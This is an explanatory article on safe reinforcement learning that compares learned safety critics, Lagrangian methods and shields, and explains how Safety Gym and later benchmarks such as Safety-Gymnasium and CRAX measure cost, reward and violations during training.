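# Learned safety critics on Safety Gym and later benchmarks: what the results show

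## What is a safety critic, and what is it compared with?

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to an unsafe state. It is used in safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error while limiting the harm from its errors. For example, when a robot is learning to walk, a safety critic can learn from recorded falls which movements tend to come before a fall, and the training program can use its estimates to steer the robot away from those movements. Researchers mostly compare safety critics with Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted penalty for unsafe events from the reward, and with shields, which check each proposed action and replace the unsafe ones.

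In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the robot's control program, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end such as a fall or a time limit. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which is usually 1 on a time step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. Depending on the paper, a violation may be an unsafe time step, an episode that contains one, or a failure that ends the episode.

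### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most work in the field starts from the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which for a single cost is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the cost limit. Theorists usually discount both totals, so later steps count for less. In the original tests on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with hazards, d was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

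Giving unsafe events a negative reward may not prevent them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a collision that subtracts 100 points from the agent's reward. The agent may still collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale wrong. With a separate limit on unsafe events, the designer doesn't have to guess how many points each one should subtract.

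The limit applies to the average over episodes, though. A policy with no unsafe steps in 39 episodes and 1,000 in one other episode meets the constraint, because it averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the whole family of methods built on this formulation.

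### The Lagrangian update

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging for cost at a rate λ, the multiplier. The policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), and after each batch of experience the multiplier moves by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

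Suppose d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ starts at 0.8. The agent can take a shortcut past a hazard, with an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 4, or a detour, with an expected reward of 2 and an expected cost of 1. At λ = 0.8, the shortcut is worth 5 − 3.2 = 1.8 and the detour 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the agent takes the shortcut. If the average cost per episode is then 60, λ rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35 to 1.15. The shortcut is now worth 0.4 and the detour 0.85, so the agent prefers the detour. If the next batch has an average cost of 40, λ rises to 1.30, and if the following batch averages 20, it falls to 1.25.

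In this example, the agent exceeded the limit for two batches, and those violations raised the multiplier enough to bring the agent back within the limit. Violations early in training are therefore a normal part of how the method works. The textbook warns of these violations and also of oscillation. A multiplier that reacts too slowly lets violations continue, while one that reacts too fast makes the policy overly cautious.

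### The Bellman equation of a safety critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic for tasks in which a failure ends the episode, such as a four-legged robot falling over or a robot hand dropping a cube. Their critic Q satisfies a Bellman equation, that is, an equation that ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)].

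Here s is the current state, a is the action, and the cost c is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, the policy's action there is a′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In a failure state, the factor (1 − c) makes the second term zero, so Q = 1. In any other state, Q is γ times the expected value of Q at the next step. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use the same equation in *Recovery RL* and note that with γ = 1 it gives the probability of a future violation.

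Take a robot on a table, three forward steps from falling off the edge, with a policy that always steps forward. Let γ = 0.9 and let every estimate start at 0. Each pass of learning applies the equation once to every state, using the estimates from the pass before:

| State and action | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen (c = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step from the fall, forward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
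| Two steps from the fall, forward | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Three steps from the fall, forward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

The only failure signal in the data is the 1 in the top row. Each pass moves it back one action, and after four passes the critic assigns a high risk to a step that was harmless in itself. The discount weakens the signal with each step back. At γ = 0.9, an action that is certain to lead to failure 16 steps later has a value of about 0.19, so a rule that rejects actions above 0.2 would allow it.

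A safety critic's values also depend on what the agent does afterwards. If the policy stops safely half the time when it is two steps from the fall, the value three steps away drops to 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0), or about 0.36. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) instead defines its safety critic using the lowest-risk next action rather than the policy's own. The value three steps away is then 0, because the robot can still stop. The term "safety critic" can therefore refer to either the risk under the current policy or the risk under the most careful behaviour available.

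For larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table. Training minimizes the squared difference between the network's output and the right-hand side of the equation, computed from recorded transitions. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the records include the reckless policies of early training, a cautious action can look dangerous merely because reckless actions followed it. So they train their critic on data from policies that the critic already restrains. Conservative safety critics, by contrast, are designed to err towards overestimating risk.

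When an episode continues after an unsafe event, the factor (1 − c) drops out and the equation becomes Q = c + γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]. Authors tend to call this version a cost critic. It estimates discounted future cost, which can be far above 1, so a threshold on it is no longer a probability.

### Three uses of a critic

An estimate of risk changes nothing until the training program acts on it, and the literature has three main ways of doing so.

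- **As a penalty.** The policy's training objective subtracts λ times the critic's estimate, so the policy drifts towards actions with lower estimated risk. The policy's own choice still goes straight to the environment.
- **As a test that rejects actions.** The program samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimate exceeds a risk threshold, and picks from the rest. If none passes, Srinivasan and colleagues take the action with the lowest estimate.
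- **As a switch.** When the estimate for the proposed action exceeds the threshold, a different policy takes over. Recovery RL uses a recovery policy, trained to bring the estimated risk down.

The categories overlap. Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, rejects actions and also adds the critic to the objective as a penalty with a multiplier. In their simulated navigation task with two lava pits, the agent went all the way round the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and straight between them when it was 0.2.

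They also prove that rejection keeps the discounted probability of failure under the threshold throughout training. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right and that its data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. They say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments, and neither is guaranteed for a neural network trained on a finite number of falls.

### Critics inside Lagrangian methods

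In a comparison described as "safety critics against Lagrangian methods", both sides often have a critic, even though the phrase suggests that only one does. Whether both do depends largely on how the algorithm uses data.

On-policy learning, as in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates a policy only with data that policy has just collected, then discards it. Off-policy learning, as in soft actor-critic (SAC), stores old transitions in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed.

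SAC improves its policy using a learned function that estimates how good each action is. To respect a constraint, it needs a second function, called a cost critic, that estimates the expected cost of each action. SAC-Lagrangian therefore has a critic, which it uses as a penalty. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), an early example, updates the ordinary SAC networks at every step and then the safety critic and the multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) also trains separate critics for reward and safety, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two cost networks to guard against underestimating the risk.

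An agent can be trained without a separate safety critic. A simple baseline in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) trains one value network on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ after an episode that violated the constraint and lowering it otherwise. However, the whole network has to adapt to every large change in λ, which is slow. Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this because the cost of an action does not depend on λ.

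PPO-Lagrangian is a less clear case. It uses cost advantages, which measure how much more cost an action led to than the policy's average in that state. It commonly learns a cost value for states alone. The agent cannot use this value to rank or reject proposed actions before trying them unless it also has a model of where each action leads.

Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the same pretrained safety critic to Recovery RL and to four of the methods they compared it with, including a plain Lagrangian method and SQRL, and built all of them on SAC. The only methods without the critic were one that ignored constraints and one that used a fixed reward penalty. Any difference between Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method in that comparison therefore comes from how each method uses the critic's estimate, not from the presence of a critic.

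Lagrangian methods can also fail because of their critics. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its SAC-Lagrangian baseline produced cost estimates of about −800, when only values from 0 to 100 were possible. The policy was minimising λ times the estimate, nothing stopped the estimate from falling, and the reward collapsed with it. Setting a floor of zero on the estimate fixed the problem. On the paper's navigation tasks, the same baseline keeps λ at zero for the first 100,000 steps, so cost has no weight in the policy's objective during that time. A count of violations during training will include those steps.

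Replay data also make the multiplier harder to update, because it should depend on the current policy's cost, while the data come from older policies. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in preliminary experiments, updating the multiplier frequently from these older samples made it overshoot and kept it from settling. Waiting for fresh samples makes the multiplier more stable but requires more experience.

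### Shields

A shield is a component that lets only safe actions pass from the agent to its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and overrides the choice only when it is unsafe.

An algorithm computes the classical shield before training from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "a valve, once opened, stays open for three seconds". The abstraction is a simplified model with finitely many states. It must allow for everything the real environment can do, but it need not contain exact dynamics or probabilities. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in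 which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits, and blocks every action from which the agent could be forced into a violation.

Their worked example is a 100-litre water tank. Inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 more. Computing this limit requires no overflows, whereas a safety critic would have to learn it from them. If the abstraction is right, the shield's guarantee holds from the first step of training, however badly the agent has learned.

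Such an abstraction is easy to write down for a water tank but very hard for a robot that relies on camera images, and Thananjeyan and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the constraints from data. Other designs fall between hand-written abstractions and constraints learned from data. Rao and colleagues describe safety filters that test actions with a learned value function, which is trained before the task and then used to correct the task policy's actions. Such a filter has much the same structure as a critic that rejects actions, and a comparison between them depends on what information each had before training and how many failures it took to learn the rest.

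## What do Safety Gym and its successors measure?

Safety Gym is a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach places, press buttons or push boxes without touching fragile objects or entering dangerous areas. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released it in 2019 and described it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier papers on safe reinforcement learning had used different tasks and evaluation procedures, so their methods were hard to compare. Safety Gym gave researchers shared tasks and metrics, and several later suites build on it. Safety Gym mainly measures how often a robot is in an unsafe situation, averaged over many episodes.

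### Robots, tasks and costs in Safety Gym

The suite has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to drive straight. Doggo walks on four legs and has 12 controls, three per leg.

Safety Gym also has three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives to a target area, and a new target appears elsewhere as soon as the robot arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box to a target area. The robot receives a reward for each success and smaller rewards for progress towards one.

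The unsafe elements differ in how they behave. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. Vases are fragile blocks that move when the robot touches them, and pillars are fixed obstacles. Gremlins move, so the robot has to get out of their way. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. The simulator draws a new layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

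The cost of an unsafe step is always 1, whether the robot touches a vase, stands in a hazard, or does both at once. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and continues after a violation, so a robot that takes 40 steps to cross a hazard incurs a cost of 40 and then carries on with its task.

Safety Gym's environments don't set a cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designer, and used a limit of 25 per episode in their own tests. They also scaled all actions to between −1 and 1, partly by hand-tuning, and they warn that methods that replace a proposed action with the nearest safe one can be sensitive to this scaling. Many shields and safety filters work this way, and which safe action is nearest depends on the units the designer uses for actions.

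### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues track three numbers during training:

- the average reward per episode,
- the average cost per episode, to which the limit applies,
- the cost rate, which is all cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

The first two measures describe the policy at one point in training. The cost rate describes the whole run, including violations by early policies that the agent has since abandoned. Some earlier researchers compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods whose cost seemed to spike less often. Others counted how many times the agent entered an unsafe state during training. Ray and colleagues prefer counting, and recommend including everything the agent did during training, not only its behaviour in separate test episodes.

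They call their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened per step. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. The measure also includes cost below the limit, which they prefer because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. Finally, the cost rate is easy to relate to the limit. If a run's average cost per episode is 25 or less, its cost rate is at most 25/1,000 = 0.025.

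A run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes, so it can meet that limit on average and still contain 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 unsafe steps. For Doggo, which Ray and colleagues trained for 100 million steps, the number is 2.5 million. That many unsafe steps may be acceptable if each is a brush against a vase, but not if each injures someone.

The cost rate has two weaknesses, both of which Ray and colleagues acknowledge. First, it can't distinguish steady cost from oscillating cost. An agent with a cost of exactly 25 in each episode and an agent that alternates between 0 and 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the second exceeds the limit in half of its episodes. Second, low costs later in a long run can offset high costs at the start. An agent that has a cost of 100 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each episode after that has a cost rate of 0.055 after 2,000 episodes. After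 10,000 episodes the rate is 0.019, which is below 0.025, even though the agent took 100,000 unsafe steps in the first 1,000 episodes.

To compare two agents, Ray and colleagues first check whether each meets the limit at the end of training. An agent that exceeds the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, however much reward it collects. Among agents that meet the limit and have trained for equally long, one is better if it has more reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. If one agent has more reward and the other has a lower cost rate, this rule doesn't rank them. For Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues instead combine performance and safety in a single number, the ratio of task successes to violations.

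### The 2019 baseline test

Ray and colleagues tested two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which extends TRPO by calculating the penalty for cost from scratch at every update instead of adjusting a multiplier gradually. They trained each algorithm with three seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo.

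The environments differ in how much reward and cost they offer, so the researchers divided every result by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. For cost at the end of training, they compared only the excess over 25. If PPO ended with a cost of 75 per episode and another method with 30, for example, the excesses would be 50 and 5, and the other method would score 0.1. The table gives the averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1 on every measure:

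| Method | Cost rate | Excess cost at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.784 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.331 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.24 |

The Lagrangian methods ended close to the limit but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost, so it did worse by the researchers' own rule. In the original CPO paper, CPO had been better at enforcing constraints. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor result to approximation errors in its updates and infer that their environments are harder than those in the earlier tests.

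The averages hide large differences between environments. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 0.354 on level 1 and 0.126 on level 2. By robot, it was 0.348 for Point, 0.373 for Car and 0.0 for Doggo. Unconstrained PPO learned to make Doggo walk and reach its targets, but PPO-Lagrangian did not learn to do so safely. Its excess cost with Doggo was only 0.021, so an agent can get a good safety score on these tasks while earning no reward, and the two measures have to be read together.

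Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and caution that the results don't show each algorithm's best possible performance. Three seeds per environment is also a small sample, although averaging over 18 environments partly compensates.

No method in the test used a critic to reject or replace actions. The original CPO work used a learned predictor of failures to shape the cost signal, but Ray and colleagues left it out. The 2019 results are therefore a baseline for Lagrangian methods and provide no evidence about safety critics that filter actions. Ray and colleagues considered methods with a memory or a model of the environment particularly promising, because methods without a model or a replay buffer have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Off-policy safety critics might therefore help, since their replay buffer serves as such a memory.

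### What the later suites change

Safety Gym depends on a Python interface to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, that has had no updates since 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite to work with the simulator directly and added two robots, a racing car and a four-legged "ant". They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce their oscillation, so scores from the two suites aren't strictly comparable even on tasks with the same name.

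Safety Gym's successors add tasks such as Circle, in which the robot earns reward for following a circle but incurs a cost for crossing a boundary, and Velocity, in which it earns more reward for moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. Other new tasks use several agents, camera images as the only input, or a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. In one of the hand tasks, the cost is 1 whenever a finger joint bends more than 10 degrees in either direction.

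Researchers can learn more about a method from some tasks than from others. On the Velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than unconstrained PPO, and the safe algorithms obtained similar rewards. The navigation tasks are more random, and performance on them varied more. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit at the end of training on 6 of 20 navigation tasks, and its cost was almost twice the limit on the racing car's Button task.

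The same paper compares implementations of the same algorithm. On level 1 of the Goal task with the Point robot, PPO-Lagrangian had 47% of PPO's reward and 1.5 times the permitted cost in Ji and colleagues' code. In the code released with Safety Gym, it had 66% of the reward and 0.77 times the permitted cost. A PPO-Lagrangian baseline can therefore break or meet the cost limit depending on the code used, which may make a new method look better or worse by comparison.

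Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *SafeRL-Kit* that any unsafe action by a self-driving car could be catastrophic, so the agent should keep its cost as close to zero as possible instead of staying within a budget of 25. Their suite has two driving tasks. In SpeedLimit, a car earns reward for driving along a road and incurs a cost of 1 for each step at which it exceeds 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator, the cost is 1 when the car collides with something or leaves the road. Zhang and colleagues doubled the usual traffic density in MetaDrive to make the task harder.

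SafeRL-Kit includes Recovery RL and an off-policy Lagrangian method, both with the same basic learning algorithm and network size. It is therefore one of the few suites in which researchers can directly compare switching to a recovery policy with penalising the agent for cost. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the Lagrangian method had lower costs. The suite also includes Safety Layer, which predicts the next step's cost with a model that is linear in the action, then moves the proposed action to the nearest one with an acceptable prediction. Safety Layer looks only one step ahead, whereas a safety critic estimates risk over many steps. Runs are much shorter than in Safety Gym, at 500,000 steps for SpeedLimit and 1 million for MetaDrive.

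*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) builds on Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit and extends the range of robots, tasks and constraints. It supports 7 tasks, 8 types of constraint and 11 agents, including drones and robot arms. Some tasks require movement in three dimensions, and others involve chasing or defending. All of the suite's safe algorithms are on-policy and extend TRPO with the same network design, so differences between their results should come mainly from how they handle safety.

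One of them, the Unrolling Safety Layer, uses a learned cost critic to correct actions. When the policy proposes an action a, the program works out how the critic's estimate Q_C(s,a) would change if a changed slightly, and moves a in the direction that lowers the estimate:

a_safe = a − (η/Z)·∂/∂a [Q_C(s,a) − d].

Here η is a step size, Z is a normalising factor and d is the limit. This method changes the proposed action instead of rejecting it or handing control to another policy. For example, if the policy proposes driving towards a hazard and the critic predicts less cost for steering further left, the correction adds some left steering. The method needs no recovery policy, but the critic must accurately predict how small changes to an action affect its cost, as well as the cost of the action itself.

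Two other suites have a narrower scope. Safe-control-gym simulates a pole balancing on a cart and simple quadrotors (drones with four propellers). Users can specify constraints and add disturbances. The suite supports both learned controllers and controllers based on explicit models, so it is useful for comparing learned methods with classical control. Bullet Safety Gym has navigation tasks in a three-dimensional physics simulator. Zhao and colleagues count four safe learning methods in it, including CPO.

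*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the most recent suite covered here, was designed to be fast. It runs thousands of copies of the environment in parallel on a graphics processor. On three tasks that both suites include, it reached 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues ran their whole evaluation on one processor in two weeks and estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

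CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some resemble those of Safety Gym, and others are new. In Height, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. Several of the older tasks are harder in CRAX, with more hazards or moving targets, so scores on them aren't comparable with published results from Safety-Gymnasium. The ant's Velocity task, however, closely matches the Safety-Gymnasium version. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000 on it in both suites, with a cost that oscillated around 25, but needed about half as many steps in CRAX.

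| Suite | Robots and tasks | Sources of cost | Methods that correct or replace actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Point, Car and Doggo; Goal, Button and Push | 1 per unsafe step | None |
| SafeRL-Kit | Cars; SpeedLimit and MetaDrive | 1 per step with speeding, a collision or leaving the road | Recovery RL, Safety Layer |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Adds a racing car, an ant and robot hands; adds Circle, Run and Velocity | Hazards, collisions, boundaries, speed and joint angles | None among those tested |
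| GUARD | 11 agents, including drones and arms; 7 tasks | 8 types of constraint | Unrolling Safety Layer, Safety Layer |
| CRAX | 8 agents; 8 tasks at 3 levels | 1 per unsafe step on some tasks, graded by severity on others | None |

Some CRAX tasks also give serious violations a higher cost than slight ones, which Safety Gym's binary signal doesn't. In Goal, the cost of being in a hazard grows as the robot moves towards the centre, and in Height, cost grows as the humanoid rises further above the height limit. However, Tomilin and colleagues use a cost limit of 25 for all tasks, although episodes range from 200 steps in Reach to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. This makes the limit ten times stricter in the longest tasks, where it allows an average cost of 0.0125 per step, compared with 0.125 in Reach.

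### What happens after a violation

The safety critic equation from Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that an episode ends when the agent fails, but most of these tasks continue after a failure. Safety Gym episodes run for the full 1,000 steps. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues report that unconstrained PPO averaged roughly 830 violations per episode on Doggo's Circle task, about 33 times the limit of 25, which would be impossible if the first violation ended the episode.

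CRAX ends the episode when a robot falls, but not when it enters a hazard or breaks the speed limit. A robot that can lose its balance, such as the humanoid, counts as fallen if its body leaves a normal range of heights or, for some robots, angles. Ending the episode prevents the robot from collecting any more reward, so even an agent that ignores cost has a reason not to fall, but it has no such reason to stay out of a hazard.

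In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues first tried Recovery RL with episodes that ended at the first violation, as its original design assumes. They found this made it too hard for the agent to learn to drive, so they let episodes continue. But they kept the original equation for the critic because it prevents estimates from rising above 1.

This means the critic learns something different from what the benchmark measures. The factor (1 − c) in the equation stops the critic from counting anything after the first violation. Suppose two actions both lead to a violation five steps later, but one leads to a single unsafe step and the other to 100 in a row. With γ = 0.99, the critic assigns both a value of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, while the benchmark assigns the second action 100 times the cost of the first. The critic's estimates do not favor the first action, so a method that relies on them may get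 a poor cost rate even if they are perfectly accurate.

A cost critic would continue to sum costs, but its values are on a different scale. An agent that exactly meets Safety Gym's limit has an average cost of 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, the critic's average value is therefore about 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5, far above a threshold such as 0.2.

### Cumulative violation and the CRAX results

Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO on all eight tasks, with 500 million training steps and ten seeds. The final results cover 24 combinations of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost below the limit of 25 in 96% of them but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty for cost step by step while the agent violates the constraint, had the highest reward of any safe method in eight and met the limit in 71%. FOCOPS, which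 limits the size of each policy update similarly to TRPO, had the highest in six and met the limit in 83%.

These counts depend on a sharp cut-off. On the easiest level of Goal, FOCOPS counted as unsafe with a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Ray and colleagues' rule for comparing algorithms in Safety Gym is less strict, since it accepts a cost over the limit if the excess is within noise.

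Final results also leave out everything that happened on the way, so Tomilin and colleagues introduced a measure that they call cumulative violation. If C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps of training and d is the limit, it is

CumViol = 1/(d·(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

with the integral running from the start of training, T₀, to its end, T₁. In words, it is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, as a fraction of the limit. If an agent has a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 for the rest, its excess is 50 for a tenth of the time, and its cumulative violation is 0.1 × 50/25 = 0.2.

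This measure can detect the oscillation that cost rate misses. In the earlier example, the agent with a steady cost of 25 has a cumulative violation of 0, while the agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 has one of 0.5 if the swings are slow enough to show up in C(t). But the measure doesn't count cost below the limit, so an agent with 24 unsafe steps in every episode gets the same perfect score as an agent with none. Ray and colleagues chose to count all cost to avoid this kind of result. Like the limit, both measures are averages, so a single disastrous episode barely affects either.

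Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four methods on the easiest level of each task. They also measured how quickly each method learned, using the area under its reward curve relative to the best final reward on that task. P3O had the highest average speed score, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. PPO-PID is a Lagrangian method that tries to reduce overshooting by setting the multiplier based on the current excess cost, how fast it is changing, and the excess built up so far.

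P3O was faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it also violated the constraint the most. On the humanoid's Velocity task, its excess over the limit, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. The authors write that P3O had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Circle, but they also report that no method ever exceeded the limit on Height or Pathway, so the claim can apply to at most five tasks. Judged only by final results, P3O is one of the two best methods, but those results leave out its violations during training, which matter most for a robot that learns in the real world.

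The two Lagrangian methods also differ in ways that the final results don't show. PPO-PID violated the constraint less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated it, as it was designed to do. Ji and colleagues found a similar difference in Safety-Gymnasium when they sorted the costs during training into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". Their version of the PID method spent less time in the most unsafe band than PPO-Lagrangian and earned similar rewards.

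CRAX runs fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could check how reliable such comparisons are. They trained every method with 20 seeds and calculated how the 95% confidence interval shrinks as seeds are added. With three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used, the interval extends about 40% either side of the average score, and with five seeds it extends 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was. These percentages apply to single tasks in CRAX, not to averages over 18 environments, but they are a reason to distrust small differences in any paper that reports three seeds on a few tasks.

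Settings also affect the results. Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS on three tasks. Final cost mostly stayed close to the limit, but reward varied much more. On the easiest level of Push, lowering the clip setting, which limits how far PPO can change its policy in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put all three ahead of FOCOPS, which had about 50 with its standard settings. The main comparison used 0.3, so FOCOPS's lead on this task partly reflects a setting unrelated to safety.

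The limit also affects rewards. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, the algorithm adapted to each, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it to 35 increased the reward. Results at a limit of 25 therefore can't simply be extended to stricter limits.

CRAX includes only one off-policy safe method, SAC-Lagrangian, which was tested separately on four tasks and met the cost limit on all of them. On the humanoid's Height task it had a reward of 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO-Lagrangian had a higher reward on Goal and on the ant's Velocity task. SAC-Lagrangian's final costs on those two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, so it was far more cautious than the limit required.

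## How do conservative safety critics work, and what did the original tests show?

A conservative safety critic is trained to overestimate risk, so its errors tend to make an agent too cautious rather than too reckless. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues introduced the method (CSC) in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), at about the same time as Srinivasan and colleagues introduced SQRL. Both methods reject proposed actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. Both teams found that their critics reduced failures during training, but each used its own tasks, and the proofs in both papers guarantee less than they seem to.

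### SQRL

SQRL trains an agent in two phases. During pretraining, the agent practises an easier version of its task in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and learns both a policy and a safety critic. During fine-tuning, it learns the real task while the critic rejects actions that look too risky.

During pretraining, the program favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because the outcomes of these borderline actions provide the most information about where the danger begins. During fine-tuning, it chooses among the actions below the threshold, favouring those the policy makes more probable.

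Srinivasan and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7 for the critic. They tuned both during pretraining, since trying bad values on the real task would cause the failures they wanted to avoid. With a discount of 0.7, the critic gives little weight to failures more than a few steps away. An action that is certain to cause a failure seven steps later has a value of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the agent can still take it.

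The threshold also isn't a limit on the chance of failing in an episode. Suppose a robot has the same probability p of falling on every step. The critic's equation then gives Q = 0.7p/(0.3 + 0.7p), which equals 0.1 when p is about 0.048. A robot with nearly a 5% chance of falling on each step would therefore meet the threshold but fall within 100 steps more than 99% of the time.

The proof that rejection keeps the critic's value under the threshold also requires every action to have either no chance of leading directly to a failure or a chance greater than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the proof doesn't cover an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure.

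The team tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the navigation task, "Drunk spider", random noise in the agent's movements can make it fall into one of two lava pits. Minitaur, a four-legged robot, learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second in pretraining and then has to reach 0.4 without falling. In the third task, a five-fingered robot hand learns to turn a cube by 90 degrees and then by 135, without dropping it.

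They compared SQRL with five methods and gave each the same two phases of training:

- SAC without any constraint,
- CPO,
- worst-case policy gradients, which optimise a pessimistic prediction of performance,
- SAC with an ensemble of ten critics, which gives a cautious estimate of reward,
- risk-sensitive Q-learning, which penalises the agent for the safety critic's risk estimate, scaled by a multiplier.

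The last of these is the closest to a Lagrangian method with a safety critic.

With SQRL, the drunk spider agent fell 1% of the time. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster with SQRL, roughly a third as often as with unconstrained SAC. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but SAC became better at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that SQRL can be too cautious on this task. Researchers still use critics of this type as a baseline, for example in *SEVI* (2026).

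These failure rates cover fine-tuning only. Minitaur's fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 500 steps per episode, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell at least about 50 times. The rate excludes any falls during the 500,000 steps of pretraining that came before. SQRL therefore needs a pretraining environment where the agent can fail without serious consequences and where the dangers resemble those of the real task.

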